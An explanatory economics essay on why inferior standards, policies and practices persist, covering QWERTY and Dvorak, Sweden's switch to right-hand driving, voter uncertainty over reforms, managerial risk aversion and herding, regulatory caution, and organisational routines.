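The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of a bad standard that survived. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made it famous among economists. Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867 and spent the next six years rearranging its keys, partly to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873, putting all the letters of "type writer" in the top row so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

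The QWERTY layout had only a small lead at first. Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and other inventors soon found ways to avoid jamming. One rival keyboard, the "Ideal", had a row of ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these competing machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David traces this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. A typist's training was useful only on a matching machine. Offices had reason to buy QWERTY because more typists knew it, and typists had reason to learn it because more offices had it. Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Under these conditions one layout was bound to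 become standard, but which one depended on small early events.

This account convincingly explains why the industry settled on a single keyboard, but it does not show that the keyboard was a bad one. To argue that it was, David compared it with a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that typists gained enough speed on the Dvorak keyboard to repay the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

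In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. A summary of the critics' case on the website Yarchive gives some of the reasons. Dvorak himself was the Navy's chief expert on time-and-motion studies and directed its wartime study. A later study for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the American government, ended serious efforts to change keyboards. Modern ergonomic research has also found little advantage in Dvorak's layout.

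Dvorak may still have a small advantage over QWERTY. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, asked eight experienced QWERTY typists to type common pairs of letters on both keyboards, and found Dvorak 4% faster. A test this small, using only pairs of letters, cannot establish how fast people would type whole documents. If the figure is right and retraining takes 100 hours, a typist would need 2,500 hours at the keyboard to make up the time. That is more than a year of full-time typing, and many people would reasonably decide not to switch.

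The ten-day figure also fits badly with the coordination explanation. An employer with a room full of typists could have bought new machines, retrained everyone and come out ahead within weeks, whatever other employers did. David says firms had little incentive to pay for training that workers could take elsewhere. That is a good answer when training takes years to pay for itself, but few typists would have left within ten days.

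Computers later removed most of the need for coordination. David mentions that the Apple IIc had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak. Anyone who types on their own computer can now change the layout without buying anything or persuading anyone. Most people have still stayed with QWERTY, which suggests that the gain is too small to justify relearning or that habit is holding them back, rather than a failure to coordinate.

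Some of the critics go further and defend QWERTY as efficient. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) finds that QWERTY and its foreign relatives were each highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. A 1999 column from *The Economist*, reposted by the Independent Institute, concluded that the standard is efficient and that the market did not fail. The evidence against Dvorak does not establish that much, since an untested layout could be better. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) more usefully distinguishes the plain fact that the past influences the present from the bolder claim that it traps us in choices that no longer suit us. The keyboard is poor evidence for the bolder claim, though it does show the past's influence well.

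### Changing on the same day

Railways are a clearer case of people who need to change together. Trains can run straight from one company's line to another's only if both lines have the same gauge, which is the distance between the rails. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, new railways have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers would have preferred another. Companies with existing lines have been reluctant to change gauge unless neighbouring companies did too.

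Railroad companies in the American South solved this problem in 1886. Their tracks were wider than the North's, and they agreed to move one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track over two days. It helped that fairly few companies owned the track and that they could negotiate with each other, as in Olson's intermediate groups.

Drivers cannot arrange among themselves to switch sides of the road. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, while drivers in neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which made it harder to see past the vehicle in front when overtaking. A driver who thought the right was better could not switch alone, because that would have meant driving into oncoming traffic. The change would have been disastrous even if 44% of drivers had made it.

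Sweden's parliament voted in 1963 to switch to driving on the right, and the switch took place on 3 September 1967. The authorities kept most traffic off the roads that night. At ten to five in the morning, the remaining drivers stopped, crossed to the other side and waited until five o'clock. Road accidents fell at first, probably because people were driving carefully, and later returned to roughly their earlier level. The government did not face prolonged resistance from people who wanted to keep left, since nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else is on the right.

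In 1955 the Swedish government held an advisory referendum on switching to driving on the right, and about 83% of those who voted wanted to stay on the left. Coordination failure fits the earlier facts about Sweden well, but it cannot explain this result, because the referendum offered voters a way to all switch together, which is what a group with a coordination problem lacks.

Voters who opposed the change in 1955 may have had good reasons. It eventually cost about 600 million kronor, and they could reasonably have feared many deaths while people got used to it. Someone who rarely drove abroad had little to gain. But the number of cars was growing quickly, so the country could expect the change to cost more each year it waited. We cannot tell from the vote alone how much of the opposition came from such calculations and how much from attachment to the familiar side of the road.

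## Why would voters reject a reform that would benefit most of them?

Voters often have to decide before they know whether they will be among the winners, and that uncertainty alone can make a majority vote against a reform that would benefit most voters. This can happen even though a vote doesn't require anyone to act before others do, and voting takes so little effort that free riding matters much less than it does in a campaign.

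### Not knowing who will gain

Under individual-specific uncertainty, people know how many a reform will help and hurt, but not which ones. Fernandez and Rodrik illustrate its effect with a country where 60% of people work in an industry that a reform would shrink and 40% work in one that it would expand. After the reform, 60% of the population would gain 0.2 each and 40% would lose 0.2, an average gain of 0.04 per person.

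Suppose the reform is a cut in the tariff on imported cloth, which would hurt textile firms and help electronics exporters. All 40 electronics workers would gain $2,000 a year each. So would 20 of the 60 textile workers, who would move to better-paid jobs in electronics. The other 40 textile workers would each lose $2,000 a year. Together, the workers would be $40,000 a year better off.

If everyone knew how they would fare, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the textile workers know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects on average to get:

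(20 × $2,000 − 40 × $2,000) / 60 = −$667

In the original units, this is −0.067. All 60 textile workers vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40.

A one-in-three chance of gaining $2,000 and a two-in-three chance of losing it is a bad bet even for a rational voter who doesn't mind risk. The textile workers may also know that most people would support the reform once it was in force.

In Fernandez and Rodrik's full model, the uncertainty arises because some people would find it harder than others to change industries. A textile worker has to pay for training before she finds out how well she would do in electronics. A factory owner may have to spend money investigating a new product to learn what it would cost to make.

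A textile worker whose chance of winning is *p* votes yes when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *G* is a winner's gain and *L* a loser's loss. With a one-in-three chance, the gain must be more than twice the loss. In a closely divided country, it may have to be far larger. Suppose 51 of the 100 workers are in textiles and only two of them would move, but each winner would gain $40,000 and each loser would still lose $2,000. The 51 winners would gain $2.04 million in total, and the 49 losers would lose $98,000. Yet each textile worker would expect to lose about $350, so the reform would fail by 51 votes to 49.

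### Why the mistakes do not cancel out

Uncertainty can also help a reform to pass. In Fernandez and Rodrik's mirror case, 90% of people work in the declining industry. The reform gives 30% of the population a gain of 0.3 each and the other 70% a loss of 0.067 each. The winners include 20% of the population who start in the declining industry, but nobody there knows in advance who they will be. Each worker there therefore expects an average gain of (0.2 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.067) / 0.9, or about 0.015. Everyone votes for the reform, even though it leaves 70% of them worse off.

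If the country votes only once, uncertainty therefore favours neither side in general. If people can vote again, the 70% who lose from the unpopular reform find this out once it is in force, and they can repeal it. But when voters reject a reform that would have been popular, they learn nothing about who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that, over time, uncertainty favours the status quo.

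Voters who expect a reform to be repealed may also reject it, even if they would have accepted it as a permanent change. After a tariff is removed, a textile worker might pay for training that would raise her wages for twenty years, but not if she expects the tariff to return after two.

Repealing an unpopular reform can lower a country's total income. In the mirror case, the reform raises total income by about 0.043 per person, slightly more than in the first case. The 70% are right that they would be better off without it, but the minority would lose more from repeal than the 70% would gain.

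### Trade reforms that became popular later

Fernandez and Rodrik developed the argument partly to explain a pattern in past trade reforms. Authoritarian governments opened up the economies of Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Businesses opposed the reforms beforehand but became their strongest defenders afterward. Owners had found it hard to predict which industries, and which firms within them, would do well, because the reforms would change prices so much.

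The argument fits this change of mind. It also applies outside democracies, where a government follows the wishes of a middling interest group, as long as those who would gain a lot cannot easily turn the size of their gain into political influence. If lobbying were effortless and the winners could always outbid the losers, every beneficial reform would pass.

Still, the four cases do not show that uncertainty caused the original opposition. The firms that later defended free trade had survived it, and owners who had gone bankrupt no longer spoke for business. People also tend to like an arrangement more once it is in force, as San Franciscans did with the ban on plastic water bottles. And because all four reforms lasted, they are little help in estimating how often an imposed reform turns out as badly as its opponents feared.

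### When uncertainty helps reform

The economist Antonio Ciccone accepted that uncertainty can block a popular reform, but disputed that it favours the status quo overall. In a 2004 comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's article, he showed that uncertainty in their model can also lead voters to adopt and keep a reform they would have rejected if they had known how it would affect them.

Suppose 100 workers, all in textiles, are voting on a two-year reform. Under the reform, anyone who moves to electronics earns $4,000 more a year, while anyone who stays loses $1,000 a year because other goods become more expensive. Workers find out what moving would cost them only after the reform passes.

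| Number of workers | Cost of moving | Better choice | Result over two years | Vote after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1,000 | Move | Gain $7,000 | Keep the reform |
| 20 | $9,000 | Move | Lose $1,000 | Keep the reform |
| 40 | $20,000 | Stay | Lose $2,000 | Repeal it |

If the workers knew these costs in advance, the reform would fail by 60 votes to 40. Because they don't, each worker expects to gain $1,800 on average, and all of them vote for it. The middle 20 lose overall, but by the second vote they have already paid to move and will earn an extra $4,000 if the reform continues. They vote to keep it, and it survives 60 to 40.

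The gamble attracts the workers partly because they can limit their losses. Someone who finds that moving would cost $20,000 can stay where she is and lose only $2,000.

The outcome also depends on what people expect. If the middle 20 thought the reform would end after a year, they would not pay $9,000 to move, and by the second vote they would side with those who wanted to repeal it. Ciccone notes that the model can have more than one outcome because expecting a repeal can bring it about.

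Fernandez and Rodrik's central example still holds despite this criticism, since voters can reject a reform that most of them would have supported afterwards. Their broader claim that uncertainty works against reform over time holds only under some conditions. Ciccone shows that it holds in a version of the model where workers learn how good they are at the new job by trying it, and can switch and go back without spending anything. Nobody then has a past investment to protect, so a reform that most people would have rejected with full knowledge does not last, while some reforms that they would have accepted still never start. We should therefore expect the bias against reform to be strongest where people can easily go back, and weaker where they have to retrain, move house or build a new factory.

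Ciccone also points out that uncertainty can protect people from harmful reforms. Suppose a reform would give 51 voters $100 each and cost the other 49 $1,000 each. If they all know which group they are in, it passes. If none of them know, each expects to lose $439, and they reject it unanimously.

When everyone is equally uncertain, voters who care only about their average result pass exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed their total losses. In the first tariff example, the electronics workers already knew that they would gain. If they had been as uncertain as the textile workers, each of the 100 workers would have expected to gain $400, and the reform would have passed without opposition. It failed because the sure winners were a minority, and the other workers did not count those winners' gains when estimating their own.

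### Why promises of compensation may not help

When total gains exceed total losses, the winners can afford to compensate the losers. In the first tariff example, the 40 losers would need a total of $80,000 a year. The 60 winners could cover this by paying $1,333 each and still be $667 a year better off. A textile worker who trusted this arrangement would vote for the reform.

A textile worker has good reason not to trust the promise of payments. Fernandez and Rodrik observe that the majority may have an incentive to break the agreement once the reform is in force. By then 60 people are paying and 40 are receiving, so a vote to stop the payments would pass. The 20 textile workers who moved to electronics needed the promise as much as anyone before the reform, but now they would save $1,333 a year by ending the payments.

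Suppose the government keeps its promise to continue the payments with probability *h*. A textile worker has a one-in-three chance of winning from the reform, in which case she gains $2,000 but pays $1,333 of it if the promise holds. She has a two-in-three chance of losing, in which case she loses $2,000 unless the promise holds. Her average result is −$667 + $889 × *h*, which is positive only if *h* is above 75%. If she thinks the government has a 70% chance of keeping its promise, she should still vote no.

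The government could instead pay people when the reform takes effect. It would not yet know who the losers were, so it would have to pay all 60 textile workers a little over $667 for each year of expected losses. One year's compensation would total about $40,000, or $1,000 from each electronics worker, who would still keep half of the gain. A payment already made is harder to withdraw than a promise, although a later government could tax it back. If the payment covered twenty years of losses, the electronics workers would also have to fund it long before they had received most of their own gains.

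Fernandez and Rodrik raise the problem of broken promises in their conclusion but do not work it out in detail. How serious the problem is depends on the circumstances. For example, a government that wants to pass more reforms may protect its reputation by keeping its promises, and losers may be able to defend their payments in court.

### Testing the argument in the laboratory

Voters in these examples always turn out, but real voters may stay at home and let others defend their interests. Cason and Mui (2005), in *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, made taking part costly, which gave players a reason to free ride on others who wanted the same result. Uncertainty still reduced the number of reforms that passed. Raising the cost made players in both the majority and the minority less likely to take part. Cason and Mui report that standard game theory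 cannot explain this second result, and they account for it with a theory that allows people to make errors.

*Social Preferences and Voting on Reform* (Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub, 2014) tested Fernandez and Rodrik's scenarios more directly, with 320 participants at the University of Bremen. Participants played in groups of five, and each started with 240 points, worth €9.60. Every reform raised the group's total from 1,200 to 1,440 points.

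In one version, two players knew that the reform would raise them to 366 points. The other three knew that one of them, chosen at random, would also get 366 and the other two would fall to 171, so each could expect to lose 4 points on average. In the control version, the third winner also knew in advance that she would gain. Two further versions covered the opposite case, in which most of the group loses. Players voted twice. Between the votes, they learned how they had fared only if the reform had passed. The second vote determined their pay.

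| Version of the reform | Passed the first vote | In force after the second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five gain, one of them not known in advance | 10 of 16 groups | 8 of 16 |
| Three of five gain, all known in advance | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Three of five lose, but four expect a small gain | 8 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Three of five lose, all known in advance | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

If players had voted purely for their own expected gain, no group would have passed the reform in the first version, but 10 did. Paetzel and colleagues calculate that even if players had made mistakes 10% of the time, fewer than four groups would have passed it. They conclude there was no status-quo bias at group level.

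Other parts of the result fit Fernandez and Rodrik's argument better. None of the six groups that rejected the reform in the first version later reversed that decision. In the mirror case with uncertainty, seven of the eight groups that passed the reform repealed it once players knew who had lost. At the end, 8 groups had the popular reform when its third winner was unknown, compared with 12 when she was known, although with so few groups this difference could be due to chance.

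The first version was also a weak test because the average loss was only 4 points, or 16 cents, about 3% of what a lucky player could gain. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, the expected loss is a third of the possible gain. Someone who enjoyed a gamble, or was mildly generous to the group, could easily ignore 16 cents.

Paetzel and colleagues attribute the extra support to generosity. Before voting, each player had chosen between equal and unequal ways of sharing points with a stranger. Players in the losing role were more likely to vote for the reform if they had been more willing to take less than the stranger to increase the pair's total. Some players who were sure to gain voted against the reform because they disliked inequality. In the first vote, 28% of players in the losing role voted yes, and 10% of those sure to gain voted no. Paetzel and colleagues estimate from these rates that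 a reform could pass even if its losers outnumbered its winners by 1.8 to 1.

That estimate is too optimistic. Of the 54 yes votes from the losing role, 31 came from the version in which those players expected to gain, so self-interest would have led them to vote the same way. In the two versions without uncertainty, 7 of the 80 players who were sure to lose voted yes and 7 of the 80 who were sure to gain voted no, so generous losers and egalitarian winners cancelled each other out. However, players in the losing role were less likely to vote yes when they thought their vote would decide the result. More people may be willing to vote for the common good in a national election, where a single vote almost never decides the result.

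### Misjudging how others will respond

In the explanations so far, voters understand what the reform would do to the country as a whole. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, argue that voters also systematically underestimate how much a new policy will change other people's behaviour, even though they see its direct cost or benefit.

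Two hypothetical farms share a lake. Keeping its waste out of the water costs a farm 4 and is worth 10 to the other farm. Each does better by polluting, whatever the other does, so both pollute and both get 0. If both kept the lake clean, each would get 6. If a tax took 1 from a farm that kept its waste out and 7 from one that didn't, each would do better by keeping its waste out, whatever the other did, and both would end up with 5.

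A farmer who understands how her neighbour will respond should vote for the tax. One who thinks the neighbour will go on polluting expects to pay the tax, clean up her own waste and get nothing in return, a result of −5. Suppose she thinks the neighbour will keep the lake clean with probability *r* without the tax and *q* with it. She expects 10*r* without the tax and 10*q* − 5 with it, so she votes yes only if *q* is more than 50 percentage points higher than *r*. She may therefore wrongly vote no if she underestimates *q* or overestimates *r*.

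*A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) describes an experiment by Dal Bó and his co-authors in which a majority of participants rejected a beneficial reform, preferring to keep a game in which both players do badly. Ghidoni and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,104 participants, who played the game without a tax for five rounds and then voted on whether to introduce one. Only 27.5% voted for the tax. The experimenters never used the word "tax", so a dislike of taxation can't explain the votes. Participants who were more pessimistic about how others would behave under the new rules were more likely to oppose the change, and many opponents also expected too much cooperation under the old rules.

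To test whether these beliefs were the obstacle, Ghidoni and colleagues offered other participants a different reform. Instead of a tax, it made a player who did not cooperate pay a prize to one who did. In the lake example, a prize of 6 would turn the clean farm's loss of 4 into a gain of 2. Even a farmer who expects her neighbour to pollute would then want the reform, and if both farms cooperate, neither pays. Support rose to 70% with this reform, and reached 41.7% when the experimenters combined a prize with the tax.

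These participants had played under the old rules before they voted, so attachment to the status quo might have influenced them. Ghidoni and colleagues concluded after further checks that it was not the main cause of their opposition. Playing more rounds reduced opposition to both reforms that included a tax, which suggests that some people changed their minds when they saw what others did.

Some voters may have a better reason to be suspicious. Ghidoni and colleagues cite work by Ali and others (2025) showing that people can rationally treat other voters' support for a reform as a bad sign. For instance, a textile worker who sees that electronics workers strongly support cutting the tariff may infer that much of their gain will come at her expense.

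Unlike these suspicions, the mistake that Dal Bó and his co-authors describe can also lead people to support changes whose obvious direct benefits later disappear as behaviour adjusts. Drivers may vote for a wider road because they picture today's traffic with an extra lane and overlook the cars that the lane will attract. The mistake holds back a beneficial change mainly when voters can see at once what they would lose, but the benefit depends on other people behaving differently.

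## Why do organisations and their managers keep to established practice?

A manager who tries something new takes a personal risk, while most of the gain goes to the organisation. The economist Richard Thaler saw this problem while teaching executives from a print media company. Enterprise Garage's *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation* retells the story from Thaler's book *Misbehaving*. Thaler asked 23 executives, who each ran a separate division, whether they would make an investment with an equal chance of earning $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said yes. The chief executive, who was also there, wanted all 23 investments. In a 2017 interview, Outlook Business' *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly*, Thaler gave the number of executives as 22 but again said three had accepted.

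The chief executive was right about the company's interest. Each project is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or $0.5 million on average, so 23 of them are worth $11.5 million. If they succeed or fail independently, the company has about a 4.7% chance of losing money, which happens only when seven or fewer succeed. The risk would be much greater if all the projects depended on the same thing, such as the advertising market, because they could all fail together.

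The executives explained that a successful project might earn them a pat on the back, or at most a bonus of three months' salary, while a failed one could lose them their job. If a manager has a chance *f* of losing her job after a failure, and losing it would set her back a year's pay, then by accepting a project with even odds of success she expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 12 × *f* months' pay. This is negative if *f* is above 25%, so even a manager with no bias would refuse the project if she thought her boss fired people for one failure in three.

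### Judging each risk by itself

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave a psychological explanation in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people treat each problem as unique and ignore the other gambles they will face, so they overlook how much of the risk would cancel out across them.

An executive who weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains will turn down one of Thaler's projects, because it feels to her like 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 1, or −0.25. If she considers two such projects one at a time, she will refuse both. Together, they have a one-in-four chance of earning $4 million, a one-in-two chance of earning $1 million and a one-in-four chance of losing $2 million. That feels like 1 + 0.5 − 1.25, or +0.25, so she will accept them as a pair.

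A larger survey suggests that many managers are more cautious than this. In 2012, the consultancy McKinsey asked 1,500 managers about a $100 million investment that would either return $400 million or lose everything. The investment breaks even on average when the chance of loss is 75%. The managers would accept only an 18% chance of loss, and just 9% of them would accept 40% or more. They were equally cautious when the investment was $10 million and the possible return $40 million, although a large company could easily absorb that loss. Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (2020) quotes these results from an article by Lovallo, Kahneman and two colleagues.

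Ordinary loss aversion can't account for these answers. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains should accept up to a 60% chance of losing the $100 million. To stop at 18%, a manager would have to weigh losses almost 14 times as heavily. Managers' fear for their careers may explain some of the difference, although the question was hypothetical.

Managers may also distrust the forecasts they receive. In a survey that Rasmusen (1992) cites, 59% of respondents agreed that people who evaluate forecasts generally consider them optimistic and adjust them to compensate. Kahneman and Lovallo think this distrust is often justified, because planners base predictions on their own plans and neglect how similar projects have turned out. Some of managers' caution may therefore offset planners' optimism. But even if planners always doubled the true chance of success, a manager in the McKinsey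 survey would break even at a stated chance of 50%, and most wanted more than 80%.

Lovallo and his co-authors examined a year's investments at one successful company and estimated that it could have improved its performance by nearly a third if junior managers had taken the risks the chief executive preferred. The estimate covers only that company and assumes that the chief executive's attitude to risk was the right one.

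Executives in oil and gas exploration seem to be less cautious. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* attributes this to their companies rewarding them for the results of a group of wells, as many as 20 in one company, so a single dry well does little harm to anyone's record. But people who are comfortable with risk may also be more likely to go into the oil business.

Owning too much company stock can make executives more careful rather than bolder, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives* (2017), on research by Todd Gormley and David Matsa. An executive may have both her salary and most of her savings tied to one company, while an ordinary investor can spread her savings over hundreds.

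People can be too cautious even when a failure would not get them fired. Bhargava and Hyde (2023) studied 20,133 employees at 18 large North American firms who chose their own goal and received a reward only if they met it. Nearly half chose a lower goal than the one that would have earned them the most on average, and the average loss was 46% of the potential rewards. The pattern held for rewards from $69 to $4,500. Yet the employees were overconfident about how productive they would be, which should have led them to choose goals that were too high. Bhargava and Hyde also found that loss aversion could not explain the choices. A company that stopped punishing failure might therefore still have many cautious employees.

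### Failing in the usual way

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, turned this idea into a model in which managers copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. The copying is bad for society but rational for a manager who worries about how employers will judge her.

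A simplified version shows how this works. Anna and Ben manage two similar hospitals. Each must choose between the usual scheduling system and a new one, and everybody will later learn which was better. Half of all managers are good and half are poor. Good managers all see the same information, which is right 75% of the time. Poor managers see nothing useful and are right half the time. If each manager follows their own information, employers will afterwards put the chance that Ben is good at:

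| | Anna was right | Anna was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben was right** | 64% | 50% |
| **Ben was wrong** | 17% | 50% |

When both are wrong, employers think no less of Ben, because good managers could have been misled together. When Ben alone is wrong, he can be good only if the information misled him and Anna was a poor manager who guessed right by luck. The chance of that is about 3%, against about 16% that Ben is poor and alone in being wrong, so his reputation drops to 3/(3 + 16), or about one in six.

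Now suppose Anna has chosen the usual system and Ben's information favours the new one. If the usual system turns out to be better, Ben's reputation will be 64% if he copied Anna and 17% if he did not. If the new system turns out to be better, his reputation will be 50% either way. Copying her therefore never leaves him with a worse reputation than choosing the new system. Employers may realise that he is copying and so learn nothing about him, but he still avoids the risk of being wrong alone.

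In this example, copying protects Ben because good managers tend to make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein claimed that their result depended on this tendency. In a comment on the article, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the model will usually herd even without it. The argument therefore applies more widely, since managers in different industries may have little information in common.

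Jeffrey Zwiebel proposed a different model in 1995, in which managers avoid a new method even when it is better on average. Employers can judge a manager fairly accurately if she uses the same method as everyone else, because the others' results show what to expect. If she uses a new method, they can't tell whether a bad year was her fault. An average manager who would keep her job if judged accurately has little to gain from this uncertainty, and might be fired because of it. Very good managers can innovate with little risk to their jobs, and very bad ones have little to lose, so the model predicts that average managers will be the most cautious.

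In a 1999 study of American mutual fund managers, Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found some evidence that career concerns lead managers to make conventional choices. Younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor results, and they held more conventional portfolios. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's argument, although younger managers may also have chosen conventional portfolios because they had less experience and fewer ideas of their own.

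Employers can make managers more cautious by misremembering which risks they supported. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, Thaler describes a chief executive who approves a promising gamble and, after a competitor brings out something better, remembers never having liked the idea. A manager who expects this will avoid even a risk that her boss supports.

Yet Thaler told Outlook Business that the most important error in managers' decisions is overconfidence, not timidity. Overconfident chief executives pay too much for other companies and start ventures that make no sense. The two errors can occur in the same company, partly because they affect different people. A company may have a chief executive who overpays for a rival and accounts managers who won't risk replacing an obsolete billing system.

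### Why regulators are cautious

Public officials can face a similar imbalance. When a regulator approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, the victims are identifiable and the official's signature is on the approval. But people who die waiting for a useful drug that was delayed usually don't know that it could have saved them.

If a drug has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 20% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and nobody can learn any more about it, approving it would save 600 lives on average. An official who expects ten times as much blame for a death caused by approval as for one caused by delay will approve a drug like this only if the chance of harm is below one in eleven, or about 9%. At 20%, the official will reject it. The extra weight on deaths from approval comes from the public and the press, although the choice looks like extreme loss aversion on the official's part.

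Henry Miller led the team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the early 1980s. He later recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, but his supervisor refused to sign, worried about how such a quick decision would look if something went wrong. The agency approved the insulin about a month later, so in this case the worry did little harm.

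Caution has also saved people. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Her refusal to approve it spared the United States most of that harm. Regulators can often require another trial, and being able to wait is more valuable when a mistake would be permanent.

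Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to calculate how strict the FDA should be. The usual standard for a trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. They weighed the harm from useless drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones, and found that the best figure was about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, and between 1% and 2% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer, which suggests that the problem is applying a single convention to every disease. If regulators simply feared blame for approving drugs, we would expect the standard to be too strict in both cases.

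The imbalance also shrinks when the people harmed by delay can campaign against it. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs, and the agency soon announced quicker procedures for drugs to treat life-threatening illnesses. The activists were easier to organise than most patients because they already knew they were ill and knew which drugs they were waiting for.

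### Deciding for other people

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that many bad arrangements persist because the people who could change them would gain little by doing so, or would even lose. He adds that such arrangements can also persist because the people who decide cannot tell which of their advisers is right, or because a system has so many faults that nobody can improve it alone.

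One of his examples concerns infants who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. The usual American product contained fat from soybean oil, which doctors suspected of damaging the infants' livers. A product made with fish oil was available in Europe, but for years American hospitals needed special permission to use it. The officials who could have made it available would not have earned more by doing so, and the parents mostly did not know it existed.

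The FDA approved the fish-oil product in 2018 for children who already had this kind of liver disease, but noted that nobody had shown it could prevent the disease. Limited evidence may therefore explain some of the delay. Yudkowsky's observation applies to almost every official and manager, including those who adopt good ideas quickly. Doctors at a Boston hospital went to a lot of trouble to obtain the fish-oil product for their patients, though they too had little to gain personally.

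Decision-makers sometimes have more definite reasons to object. They may distrust promises of compensation, as the textile workers in the tariff example might. If a new computer system would cut a department from 40 people to 10, its head may not believe a promise of an equally good job elsewhere, because a new chief executive could break that promise. Kingston and Caballero (2008), in *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change*, describe Gary Libecap's view that people agree more easily on small adjustments than on large changes. The department head might accept a system that cut only two jobs.

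### Routines

A manager who has every reason to adopt a new method still has to change the way many people work. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that organisations keep most of their practical knowledge in routines. A hospital can discharge a patient without anyone knowing the whole procedure. The doctor signs a form, the pharmacist prepares the drugs and a porter brings a wheelchair, each responding to what someone else has just done.

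People remember an established procedure by carrying it out, and they could not write all of it down. If a manager replaces one part, other people may stop receiving signals they depend on. For instance, a nurse may have used a paper form to check that someone had telephoned the family. When an electronic form replaces it, nobody makes the call, and nobody had known the old form served this purpose.

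Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce. Staff and managers have usually settled, without much discussion, how hard people work and who gives orders to whom. A new method can reopen these questions. If it lets nurses order a test that previously needed a doctor's approval, doctors may oppose it even if they agree the change is better for patients.

Routines let people do complicated work without discussing every step, so they are not necessarily a form of bias. They become a problem when people have a good reason to reconsider one but do not.

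### Searching only when results disappoint

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March proposed that managers set a target and start looking for something better when results fall below it. They first try ideas close to what they already do, and stop when they find one that is good enough.

If a hospital's target is an infection rate below 5% and its rate is 4%, its managers will not look for improvements, even if another hospital has a method that would cut the rate to 1%. Their figures don't show the benefit they are missing, so, like a household that never compares insurance plans, they cannot tell whether a search would be worth the expense.

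Managers also adjust their targets to past results, so they can miss a slow decline. Suppose a factory delivers 95% of its orders on time, and the share falls by two percentage points a year. Each year, managers set the new target halfway between the old target and the last result. The target falls too, and stays less than four points above the result. If managers act only when the shortfall reaches five points, they will never act. After ten years, the factory will deliver only 75% of its orders on time, against a target of about 79%.

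In 1998, Henrich Greve tested part of this theory with American radio stations. Stations were less likely to change their format, for example from rock to news, when their share of listeners was above the level they were likely aiming for. This supports the idea that satisfied managers leave things alone, but it does not show that they were wrong to do so, since a station with many listeners has more to lose by changing.

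Cyert and March thought that success can also help organisations try new things. Successful organisations have spare money and staff, which they can put into experiments that nobody could justify in a bad year. But people tend to use these resources for what interests them, which may not be the most useful change.

### Getting better at the wrong thing

Practice with a method can also keep an organisation from changing it. In a 1988 article, Barbara Levitt and James March described a "competency trap", in which people become so good at an inferior method that a better one seems worse when they try it.

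Suppose a workshop makes 100 chairs a day. With a new method, its workers would make only 70 a day in the first week, but their daily output would rise by five chairs each week until it reached 130. They would reach their old output in the seventh week and make up the lost chairs by the end of the thirteenth. From then on, they would make 30 more chairs a day than before. But if the manager tries the method for only four weeks, she will see an average of 77.5 chairs a day and conclude that it has failed.

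If she waits a few years to try again, the workers may have raised their output with the old method to 110 chairs a day. The new method will then seem even worse at first and take longer to become worthwhile. She would be right to keep the old method if the workshop were closing in ten weeks, but otherwise she would be judging the new one too early.

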